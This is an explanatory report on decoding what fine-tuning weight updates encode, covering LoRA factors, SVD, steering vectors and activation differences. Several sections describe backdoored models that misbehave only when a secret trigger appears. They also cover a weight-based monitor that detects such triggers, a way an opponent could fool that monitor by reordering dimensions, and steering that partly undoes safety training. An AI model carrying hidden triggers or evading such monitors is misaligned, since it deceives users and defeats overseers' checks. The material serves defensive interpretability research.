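# What concepts do fine-tuning weight updates encode, and do they hold across contexts?

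## Weight updates, concepts and contexts: the terms of the question

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Developers first train a model on a very large, general body of text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection, such as medical questions with answers or conversations in a particular tone. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. For a single weight matrix W, the update is usually written ΔW. Some papers call it a "weight diff" or a "task vector" instead.

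Anyone who has both models can do the subtraction, but interpreting the result is harder. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, produces an update of 175 billion numbers (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*), none of them labeled. Researchers want to know what such an update means in human terms, whether it means the same thing whatever text the model is processing, and whether it captures relations that the training data never state.

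One reason to study weight updates is that outsiders often can't read the training data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, study weights because the datasets are often not public, or are too large to work with directly. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, collected 31 public models that 26 groups had fine-tuned to choose one label from a short list, and 11 of the 31 accompanying descriptions give no training information. With image generators, the worry is that uploaders may conceal what a model was trained to produce. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, report that a study of 221,304 model assets on the sharing site CivitAI found 33,804 flagged for targeting real individuals, and that moderators there still rely heavily on what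 uploaders choose to disclose. Even when the training data is available, a reader can learn from it only how the model might have changed, whereas the update is the actual change.

### Where an update acts

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which transforms each position separately. Both parts "read" from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "write" to it by multiplying their result by another matrix and adding the product. Hu and colleagues count six weight matrices in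 a standard layer, four for attention and two for the MLP. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

Fine-tuning changes some or all of these matrices. Where the base model multiplies an input vector x by W, the fine-tuned model computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

At any one matrix, the direct effect of the update is to add the vector ΔWx to the output. Most methods for decoding updates are ways to interpret that vector.

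Much of the evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the form of the update. Hu and colleagues introduced it to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. If W turns vectors of length d_in into vectors of length d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. A rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) entries. For a square matrix as wide as GPT-3's residual stream (12,288), a rank-1 adapter has 12,288 + 12,288 = 24,576 entries, about one six-thousandth of the full matrix's 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even at this width.

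The factorisation also splits the update into two steps. Multiplying x by A produces r numbers, each measuring how far x points along one row of A. Multiplying by B then adds up the r columns of B, weighted by those numbers. If x is at right angles to every row of A, the update adds nothing. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets A as the detector and B as the set of directions to add.

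Adapters are popular objects of study because a rank-1 adapter has only one output direction per matrix to interpret. Full fine-tuning can change each matrix in many directions. A common way to count them uses the update's singular values, which are the strengths of the rank-1 parts into which any matrix can be split. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values above 1% of the largest and found that a fully fine-tuned update had 97% of the maximum possible rank. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, scored 99.6%. By this measure the update has hardly more structure than noise, though the measure may be a poor one.

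Adapters and full fine-tuning can perform equally well and still produce weight updates that differ internally. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, and falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the two methods in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on secure and insecure code, and reports that the full fine-tuning update was diffuse. It warns against picturing full fine-tuning as a LoRA of very high rank. A decoding method that works on adapters therefore needs a separate test on full updates.

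The update at one matrix also differs from the change in the model as a whole. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same text. By the middle of the network, this difference includes the additions from every changed matrix so far and the intervening layers' responses to them. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained a rank-4 adapter on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and found that the average length of the activation difference grew from about 18 at layer 5 to about 321 at layer 38. Prasanth K writes this difference as BAx. That equation is correct for a single changed matrix that receives the same input in both models, but not for the residual stream, where many earlier changes have already altered x. Decoding the weights and decoding the activations can therefore give different answers about the same fine-tune.

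### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector that captures the concept's direction among the activations, and add that vector at chosen layers during generation. One simple way to compute the vector is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Steering is easy to undo because it leaves the weights unchanged.

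Steering is the simplest form a weight update could take. A steering vector v with strength m adds the same term, mv, for every input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant that some layers add to their output. A weight update adds ΔWx, which depends on the layer's input x. If ΔWx were nearly the same for all the inputs a model receives, the update would amount to one steering vector per matrix, and we could explain it by naming a handful of directions. If ΔWx varied a lot, a list of directions would leave out the conditions under which each one applies.

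### What it means to encode a concept

In this report, a concept is anything a person can name that explains what an update changes, such as a topic, trait, fact or relation. The literature uses "encodes" in several senses without consistently distinguishing them.

Encoding a concept can mean that someone can read the concept off a direction. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a script that takes ΔW for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, finds the main directions along which the update changes what the matrix writes, and scores them against each token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring words share a topic, that topic can be read from the weights. This is limited evidence about behaviour because, according to the paper, a high score shows that the update changes how the model writes a token but does not show that the token becomes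 more likely.

It can also mean that adding the direction to the activations shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. Both meanings come from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Ostermann and colleagues recount that the formal version of the hypothesis has one definition tied to probing (training a simple linear classifier to detect the concept in the activations) and another tied to steering, and that the two coincide under a suitable notion of angle.

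Researchers disagree about whether a direction that passes both tests really represents the concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many such directions instead track how much probability the model already gives to an answer. To test this, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to rank the likelier one higher. On new questions, the probes still picked out correct answers. A researcher could therefore mislabel such a direction "correctness" because it predicts correct answers well.

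In the third sense, which doesn't involve directions, understanding an update means being able to describe it in words that predict what the fine-tuned model does. Goel and colleagues turn this into a task of answering questions about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model, given both models. Researchers can write the answer first and then train a model to make it true, so they have a known answer to grade against. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model works references to American professional basketball into its replies if the user's message opens with a code starting 432, and otherwise answers normally. A good description has to include that condition, because "It likes basketball" names the right topic but would mispredict the model's replies in most conversations.

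Someone vetting a model wants a description that predicts its behaviour. Readable directions and steerable directions are useful but separate kinds of evidence for such a description. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of a model that links images with text, compares the semantic description of a weight change with what models do after researchers remove or keep parts of that change.

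### Three senses of context-independence

Suppose a researcher has decoded "basketball" from an update. Whether the update pushes the model towards basketball in every context depends on what counts as the same push. A matrix with four entries can show why.

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), then ΔW = b aᵀ is a rank-1 update with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). For any input x, it adds b times the number aᵀx, which here is the first coordinate of x.

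| Input x | aᵀx | Addition ΔWx | Addition minus the average (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| (3, −4) | 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, −4) |

In one sense this update is as context-independent as an update can be, because everything it adds lies along the line through the origin and (0, 2). If that line represents basketball, the update never adds anything about cookery. The sign can still change with the input, however. An input of (−1, 0) would receive (0, −2), a push away from basketball.

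A stricter sense also requires the same strength, which the example lacks. Two of the inputs get a push of length 6, but (0, 5) gets none. The matrix is the same for every input, so inspecting ΔW alone cannot show whether the strength stays the same across contexts. If every text the model processed had produced a first coordinate of 3, the same matrix would have produced the same push every time.

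Dang and Ngo stress that an update's rank also doesn't determine whether it adds the same vector for every input. A rank-1 update can add different vectors for different inputs, and a high-rank update can add almost the same vector every time if its inputs have a large part in common. Dang and Ngo therefore split what the update adds into two parts. They average the inputs over a set of prompts to get x̄, call ΔWx̄ the offset, and treat ΔW(x − x̄) as the input-dependent remainder. In the table, the offset is (0, 4), and the last column lists the remainders.

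Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use a similar split in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, with one number for each sense so far. The first is the average cosine between each input's change and the average change, which is close to 1 when all the changes point the same way. The second is the squared length of the average change as a share of the average squared length. In the toy example, the cosine is exactly 1 for both inputs that receive an addition and undefined for the input that receives none. The squared length of the average is 16 and the average squared length is (36 + 36 + 0)/3 = 24, so the share is only two thirds. Reporting only the cosine would hide the fact that one input in three is unchanged.

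In backdoors and other gated updates, the direction of the effect is fixed, but the input switches the effect on or scales its strength. If (0, 5) stands for an ordinary message and a first coordinate of 3 stands for the presence of the secret code, the toy matrix becomes a crude version of the basketball model. The direction can be found in the weights, while what turns it on depends on a and on how earlier layers produce the 3.

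The remaining sense concerns behaviour. An update might add the same vector with the same strength everywhere and still affect behaviour differently across contexts, because later layers combine the vector with activations that depend on the text. Gröger and colleagues, who built an adapter consisting of only one constant vector per layer, note that a constant parameter need not have a constant effect. Similarly, Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors that work well on average can have a negligible effect on some inputs and a counterproductive one on others.

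Yu and colleagues showed that the effect of a fixed vector can reverse depending on which answer the model already favours. They built the vector to favour correct answers and added it, with the same direction and strength each time, to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety. The vector strengthened the model's existing lean towards the correct answer, but favoured the wrong answer when the model already leaned that way. "Favours the truth" was therefore a false description of the vector's effect in half the cases they set up. The experiment used a steering vector, not a weight update, so it doesn't show that updates behave this way, but the constant part of an update passes through the same kind of later layers.

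To call an update context-independent without qualification is to say that it pushes the model towards the same concept, about equally strongly, whatever the input. Measurements of ΔWx can provide evidence that the direction and strength stay about the same, but evidence that the concept stays the same has to come from testing behaviour across varied prompts.

### Relations that the data never state

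The last part of the question is what an update contains beyond its training text. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo". Asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, the model can answer "Japanese", though no training sentence connects John Doe with any language. This is called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses a conclusion that follows from its training data but appears in neither the data nor the prompt. It does not always happen. Models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that need "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse.

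Feng and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores an association from John Doe to Tokyo, rather than a link between John Doe and Japanese, as a weight change in a few components. When the model is asked the question, earlier components, which fine-tuning has not changed in any important way, pick out "John Doe" from the prompt and pass it on. The changed components turn it into "Tokyo", and later components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese" using what the base model had already learned.

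If that account is right, a perfect reading of ΔW would find Tokyo but not Japanese, while a description that predicts the model's behaviour would have to mention Japanese. Both would be correct, under different meanings of "encode". They differ because the base model supplies the link from Tokyo to Japanese. If the base model had never learned what language people in Tokyo speak, the same stored fact would not produce an answer about language.

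## Reading concepts from the update matrices

The most direct way to decode an update is to take ΔW apart with linear algebra, without running any text through either model. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u is an output direction. They all have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ are the strengths of the parts, in descending order. Multiplying an input x by the update gives

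ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The first part measures how far x points along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁ and adds that much of u₁ to the output. The other parts do the same with their own directions and scales. So the update responds to whatever in x lies along the input directions, and it writes along the output directions. The toy matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) has one part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 2.

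*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) motivates its method with an intuition for why these directions would relate to the training data. Suppose fine-tuning repeats a single example and the matrix W receives the same input x every time. The loss depends on W only through Wx, so each step of gradient descent changes W by some vector times xᵀ. The steps sum to one vector times xᵀ, a rank-1 update with x as its input direction.

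Real fine-tuning combines updates from many examples, and the SVD of the total may not recover each example's directions. Because the SVD always returns directions at right angles, at least one will be a mixture if "basketball" and "baseball" overlap in the model's activations. If two components have equal strength, any rotation of the pair fits the total equally well.

A concept found in ΔW also may not be new to the model. Hu and colleagues compared an adapter's update with the original weights in the 48th layer of GPT-3. The update matched the original weights better than a random matrix did, but in directions that those weights did not emphasise. They concluded that the adapter may amplify features the model had already learned.

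In adapters, the first few singular values are often much larger than the rest. *MultiLoRA* (2023) found this pattern in adapters for several datasets and attributed it to LoRA's design, so it may not mean that the fine-tune learned only a few concepts. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added new vectors that had large singular values and resembled none of the base model's vectors, while full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing ones. This difference is a further reason to test decoding methods separately on updates from full fine-tuning.

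### From a direction to words

A language model's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to give each token a score called a logit. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, each of its output directions u is also a residual-stream vector, so multiplying u by the unembedding matrix gives every token a score too. The backdoor-finding script described earlier can use these scores to rank the vocabulary for each direction.

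The bottom of the list matters as much as the top because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves uvᵀ unchanged. The SVD alone therefore doesn't determine whether an update promotes or suppresses basketball words, which depends on whether v·x is positive or negative for the inputs the model receives.

The projection doesn't work for matrices that don't write to the residual stream. For example, an attention layer's query matrix produces vectors that the layer only compares with other vectors, and many adapters change only the query and value matrices. The projection is also unreliable in early layers, because later layers may transform the direction before it reaches the vocabulary. Some concepts also have no characteristic words. An update that makes a model reason in steps, for instance, might promote only a colon or a line break. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write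 Features*, describe the early SVD studies of model weights as limited in interpretability.

Running the models on text avoids part of this problem. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits on real text, so the comparison includes the effect of every layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) projects activation differences, instead of matrix directions, onto the vocabulary. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) labels adapter directions by the tokens that activate them most. One direction responded to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics.

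### Why the stored LoRA factors mislead

People share adapters as files that contain A and B, so reading the columns of B would be more convenient than computing an SVD. A minor problem is that BA has to be scaled to give the update. *Memorization* (2025), which rebuilt 560 update matrices from a rank-16 adapter, multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses before training. The more serious problem is that A and B are not unique.

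Take a rank-2 adapter in which the first column of B, b₁, stands for basketball and the second, b₂, for cookery, with a₁ and a₂ as the matching rows of A. Now replace the columns with b₁ and b₁ + b₂, and the rows with a₁ − a₂ and a₂. The product is

b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ,

which is the original update. The model behaves identically, but anyone reading the second column now finds a blend of basketball and cookery. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A give the same update as B and A. Only at rank 1 is the problem harmless, because G is then a single number that can change a direction's length and sign but nothing else.

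Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before they try to read anything. Their procedure never builds the full matrix:

1. Write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. This is the QR decomposition, in which the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles, and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Take the SVD of M, which gives M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
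4. Set U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

Because ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, the result is the exact SVD of the update, regardless of which factors the file contained. The SVD is unique except for the signs of the singular vectors and any ties between equal singular values, which W2T resolves by convention. In the W2T paper's timing test, the procedure took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for an SVD of the full matrix.

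W2T then feeds the parts to a transformer that learns to predict labels from them. Han and colleagues trained tens of thousands of adapters for this. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores an adapter with a given attribute above one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data for each adapter | Attributes to predict | W2T | GLNet | Best result from raw factors |
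|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 photos of one celebrity | 40 facial attributes | 89.64% | 89.53% | 60.66% |
| One photo of a bird | 312 bird attributes | 73.72% | 69.84% | 50.41% |
| One short text | 28 emotions | 61.25% | 47.77% | 51.78% |

GLNet, an earlier network that handles the ambiguity inside its layers, does about as well as W2T on the faces, so the benefit there comes from removing the ambiguity rather than from W2T's particular design. When Han and colleagues left out the QR and SVD steps, W2T's scores on the faces fell close to those of the raw-factor methods.

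The first two collections come from an image generator. Only the emotions come from a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and there the classifier does not do much better than guessing. A single short text is very little to learn from, so this result may understate what can be read from a normal fine-tune, but the evidence for language models is still limited.

W2T also predicted how well 10,000 adapters would score on a science quiz, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. Learning rate and training length varied across those adapters, so much of the score may be predictable from the size of the update, regardless of any concept it encodes. The retrieval test bears more directly on what the updates encode. Given an adapter trained on a few examples of a task, the method had to find others for the same task in a pool of 1,296. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, W2T averaged 65.71,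 against 43.97 for GLNet and 35.73 for comparing raw weights. W2T's scores ranged from 99.14 for harder science questions to 24.97 for school mathematics, where comparing raw weights did better (33.41). Han and colleagues had trained the encoder only on the science quiz, which may explain why it transferred best to more science questions.

### Concepts as directions across many adapters

With a large collection of adapters for the same base model, a concept can also be a direction between updates rather than within one. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* compares weights after discounting differences that don't change the model's function, and it also reports that the weights carry information about the training sets.

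In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one synthetic face. They turned each adapter into a single vector and fitted the direction that best predicted a label such as "bald". Adding the "bald" direction to another adapter made the hairline recede and then vanish, while the rest of the face stayed recognisable. This worked both on the raw weights and in a compressed space learned by a network they trained. The edits worked well for "male" and "eyeglasses", but the "oval face" edit was barely visible.

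In the learned space, the top ten directions accounted for 11.9% of the variation and the top 256 for 40.9%, so no short list of directions describes the whole collection. The fitted directions also depend on thousands of labelled adapters that share a base model. Someone examining one unfamiliar fine-tune of a language model will rarely have these.

### Monitoring a model along its singular vectors

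Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the singular vectors of a single update are useful when the purpose of the fine-tuning is unknown. In every layer, they took the updates to the two matrices that write to the residual stream and kept only the 20 strongest output directions of each. They then ran ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. Their monitor flagged a new conversation if any token's similarity fell outside one of these ranges, then widened that range.

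If the n − 1 recorded conversations and the new one come from the same source, the new one has a 1/n chance of scoring lowest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of scoring highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as more ordinary conversations are recorded.

They tested the monitor on two kinds of fine-tuned models. Backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Unlearned models were trained further to forget a topic, and for these the monitor should flag questions about that topic.

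| Fine-tune | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four trigger schemes | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, any one of three triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, 45 checkpoints | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning, 5 models | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
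| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The full fine-tuning row shows that the method isn't limited to adapters. On the reinforcement-learning models, a baseline that measured the size of the activation difference detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model.

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all the backdoors, but its table includes a rate of 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so fall inside the normal range. When they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 52.53% of prompts instead of 27.27%, but the rate by the end of the reply was still only 69.70%. Because every flag widens a range, all these rates apply to the monitor's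 first exposure to a trigger.

An alarm doesn't show that the model has learned the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan saved the fully fine-tuned models every 100 steps and estimate that the backdoors took hold around step 250. The monitor already caught every triggered prompt at step 100, both in models with a single trigger and in those that needed two triggers together. By then the update had made the trigger string stand out, but apparently the model had not yet learned to respond to it with the backdoor behaviour. A direction's strength is also an unreliable guide to its importance. In one backdoored model, the direction that they show separating triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

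They also steered the models by removing the component of the activations along a flagged direction. On some models this partly undid safety training. On the Harry Potter model it mostly failed to bring back the lost facts. When asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the steered model named the right series again, so the direction had some connection with the topic. But the model credited the series to R. L. Stine and placed the spider on an invented planet.

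An opponent who knows about the method could also undermine it by reordering the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the difference from the base model's weights meaningless. However, that difference would be implausibly large, which would reveal the reordering.

### What the singular vectors of public models suggest

Zhong and Raghunathan used conversations, rather than the vocabulary projection, to label directions taken from the weight updates of three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from the highest-scoring end and ten from the lowest, and asked it to summarize each set in at most ten words.

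All three models had labels about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The word "emoji" appeared in 26 of the labels for Qwen, 1 for OLMo and 2 for Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan checked the emoji finding on 50 prompts that invited emoji, and Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji labels and used emoji most often, but the label counts did not predict that OLMo would use them about four times as often as Llama.

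Label counts are a poor measure of what was in the training data. Between 1.74% and 3.74% of OLMo's public training data is political, yet no label was about politics, while three labels were about Midjourney prompts, which make up about 0.1% of the data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check.

Another explanation is that a direction can mix several topics. One direction in Llama had two conversations about Chinese politics among its ten most extreme examples, including the most extreme one. The others covered programming, Japanese translation and the First World War. The ten-word label described where the text had been cut off and didn't mention politics. Depending on the model, 47% to 67% of the labels contained the word "multilingual", which suggests that many directions had no single topic.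 The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Watch the Weights* listed marketing strategies among the discoveries, but the later abstract does not. The word "marketing" appears in only two to five labels per model.

### Same output directions, different input directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor uses only output directions, and a tutoring experiment from October 2026 shows what this can miss. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-32B to plan five learning activities for a student, with five choices to make in each activity, such as how much support to give. A metric scored each choice separately. The "greedy" training targets always used the highest-scoring option, so all five activities repeated the same choices. The "diversity-preserving" targets corrected one type of choice and left the others varied.

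The distribution of an update's energy across the model's matrices shows where the update is concentrated. Energy is the sum of the update's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. For the greedy adapters, between 75% and 93% of the energy was in the output projection (the unembedding described above). The output projection's update was also 18 to 30 times bigger per entry than that of any transformer layer, so the matrix's size doesn't explain the concentration. For the diversity-preserving adapters, the output projection's share was 66% to 80% in three cases and 41% in the fourth.

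Each output direction of the output projection is a list of token scores, so it can be read directly. In this matrix, the greedy and diversity-preserving updates shared 48.8% of their output directions but only 3.3% of their input directions. Two rank-1 updates, u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ, with v₁ and v₂ at right angles, show how this can happen. Both write along u, so their top tokens are identical, and someone who decoded only the output directions would give them the same label. But they respond to different inputs, since an input along v₁ activates only the first update and an input along v₂ only the second.

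Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that the two kinds of training push the same option words but in response to almost entirely different features. The shared output directions are good evidence that the option words are the same, but the evidence that the features differ is weaker. LoRA starts A at random values, and they trained each condition once without fixing the random seed. Different random starts could leave two adapters with different input directions even if both had the same training data. To rule this out, they would need to train the greedy adapter twice and measure how much the two copies' input directions overlap.

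These figures also don't show that the update contains a teaching concept. The rank-8 greedy model wrote 750 descriptions of its choices for the students in the main comparison, and 748 were copied word for word from a bank of 100 phrases in the training data. For one of the five types of choice, it gave the same option to all 200 students it had not seen in training. These results suggest that the update learned which strings to produce rather than how to adapt to a student. But this evidence comes from the model's outputs, and the energy figures are consistent with either explanation. The figures also describe adapters that could change the output projection, which many adapters don't change.

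### Reading the input side

Input directions are easier to interpret in image generators. Some of the matrices in these models receive their input directly from the text of the prompt, so a researcher can compute that input without drawing a picture. Qiu and colleagues use this to find out what an undisclosed adapter was trained to draw. The size of the update's response to an input z is

‖ΔWz‖² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …,

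so a prompt whose vectors point along the leading input directions should set off the adapter strongly. Their method scores words and phrases by how well they line up with the top two input directions at each matrix, then combines and mutates the best ones over 100 generations. Only after that does it draw images, with and without the adapter, for a shortlist of prompts. It keeps the prompt whose images are consistent, agree with those of other shortlisted prompts and differ from the base model's.

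They measured the distance between the resulting images and reference images of the hidden person or character, where lower is better. Their method averaged 0.114. The best competing method that also started with no information about the concept averaged 0.383, and one that received example images of the target averaged 0.183. For an adapter of the video-game character Chun-Li, the winning prompt contained the string "chunli".

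The method assumes that the strongest input directions reflect the main training target, and these results support that for adapters that each teach one person, character or style. Confirming the concept still requires images. Looking up words this way also doesn't work for most matrices in a language model, because their inputs depend on how earlier layers have processed the text, so an input direction in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to a particular word.

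Parameter decomposition tries to solve this for language models by learning the parts of a matrix instead of computing them with an SVD. Cao and colleagues split a weight matrix into tens of thousands of rank-1 components. Each has a direction it reads from, a direction it writes to, and a gate that determines whether it is active on a given token. Unlike singular vectors, the directions don't have to be at right angles to each other. Training pushes the active components to reproduce the matrix's output and the same gates to serve as features that reconstruct the model's activations. Each component therefore comes with a set of texts on which it is active.

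Cao and colleagues tested whether the components make sense by showing a language model four texts that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model was right 68% of the time for their components from GPT-2 small, 62% for Gemma-2-2B and 57% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 37%, 20% and 22% for components from an earlier decomposition method. In GPT-2 small, they also traced a connection from a component that responds to names such as NBC and Fox to another that writes to more general news features.

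The SVD lacks these gates, but it can read weights without data. Each decomposition with gates needed two billion tokens of text. Cao and colleagues also decomposed the complete weights of ordinary models, not the difference between two models. They list "parameter diffing", which would identify the mechanisms that fine-tuning changed, as future work.

### From directions to a sentence about behaviour

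W2T chooses from a fixed set of labels, the vocabulary projection gives a list of tokens, and Zhong and Raghunathan's labels describe the texts with extreme values along a direction. None of these methods produces a sentence about what the fine-tuned model does. Goel and colleagues' question-answering task requires more than these outputs, because a question may concern any difference between the base and fine-tuned models.

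For their model that mentions basketball when a message opens with a code starting 432, an SVD of ΔW might well return an input direction and an output direction full of basketball words. To infer the model's behavior from these directions, someone would have to work out which messages produce activations along the input direction, and what the later layers do with the basketball direction once it has been added. Both depend on the weights that the two models share, which cancel out in the subtraction that gives ΔW.

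## Reading concepts from activation differences

A researcher can bring the shared weights back into the analysis by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their activations. But the result depends on the text, and someone examining an unfamiliar fine-tune doesn't know which text to choose.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that, for many fine-tunes, concepts can be read from activation differences on almost any text. Its experiments use narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic, fact or behaviour. Researchers often use this method to make test models, called "model organisms", with a known property against which they can check a decoding method's results.

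### Turning a difference into words

The researchers ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each sample. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position, which gave five vectors per fine-tune. They call their tools for interpreting these vectors the Activation Difference Lens.

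One tool is the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and skips the remaining layers. It applies the model's final normalisation to the vector and then scores it against the vocabulary, as researchers do with the output directions of ΔW.

Patchscope sends the vector through those layers. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They replaced the model's middle-layer activation at the question mark with the averaged difference, multiplied by a scaling factor. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to predict a word for whatever the vector represents. They repeated this with two other sets of words and kept only the tokens that ranked highly all three times, which removes words that came from the prompts.

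The scaling factor affects which tokens appear. The researchers tried 30 factors and had another language model, GPT-5 mini, pick the one that gave the most coherent tokens. This selection could make a meaningless vector look meaningful, so they also scored the average activations of each model alone. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens for the differences were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, far more than for the single-model averages. Patchscope also produced more topic-relevant tokens than the logit lens.

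For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top token was "Culinary". For one trained to give risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The averaged differences also work as steering vectors. The researchers added them to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary prompts, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model offered "a cozy cat coffee". The researchers also measured how close the answers were in meaning to the fine-tuning data, leaving out the cat model because its number sequences don't allow a useful comparison. Steered answers were much closer than unsteered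 ones.

### What an agent can infer from the readings

The researchers tested these tools on 33 models built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Fine-tune | What the training does | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Asserts a false claim in 40,000 synthetic documents | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Harmful advice | Teaches bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which makes the model misbehave on other topics too (emergent misalignment) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
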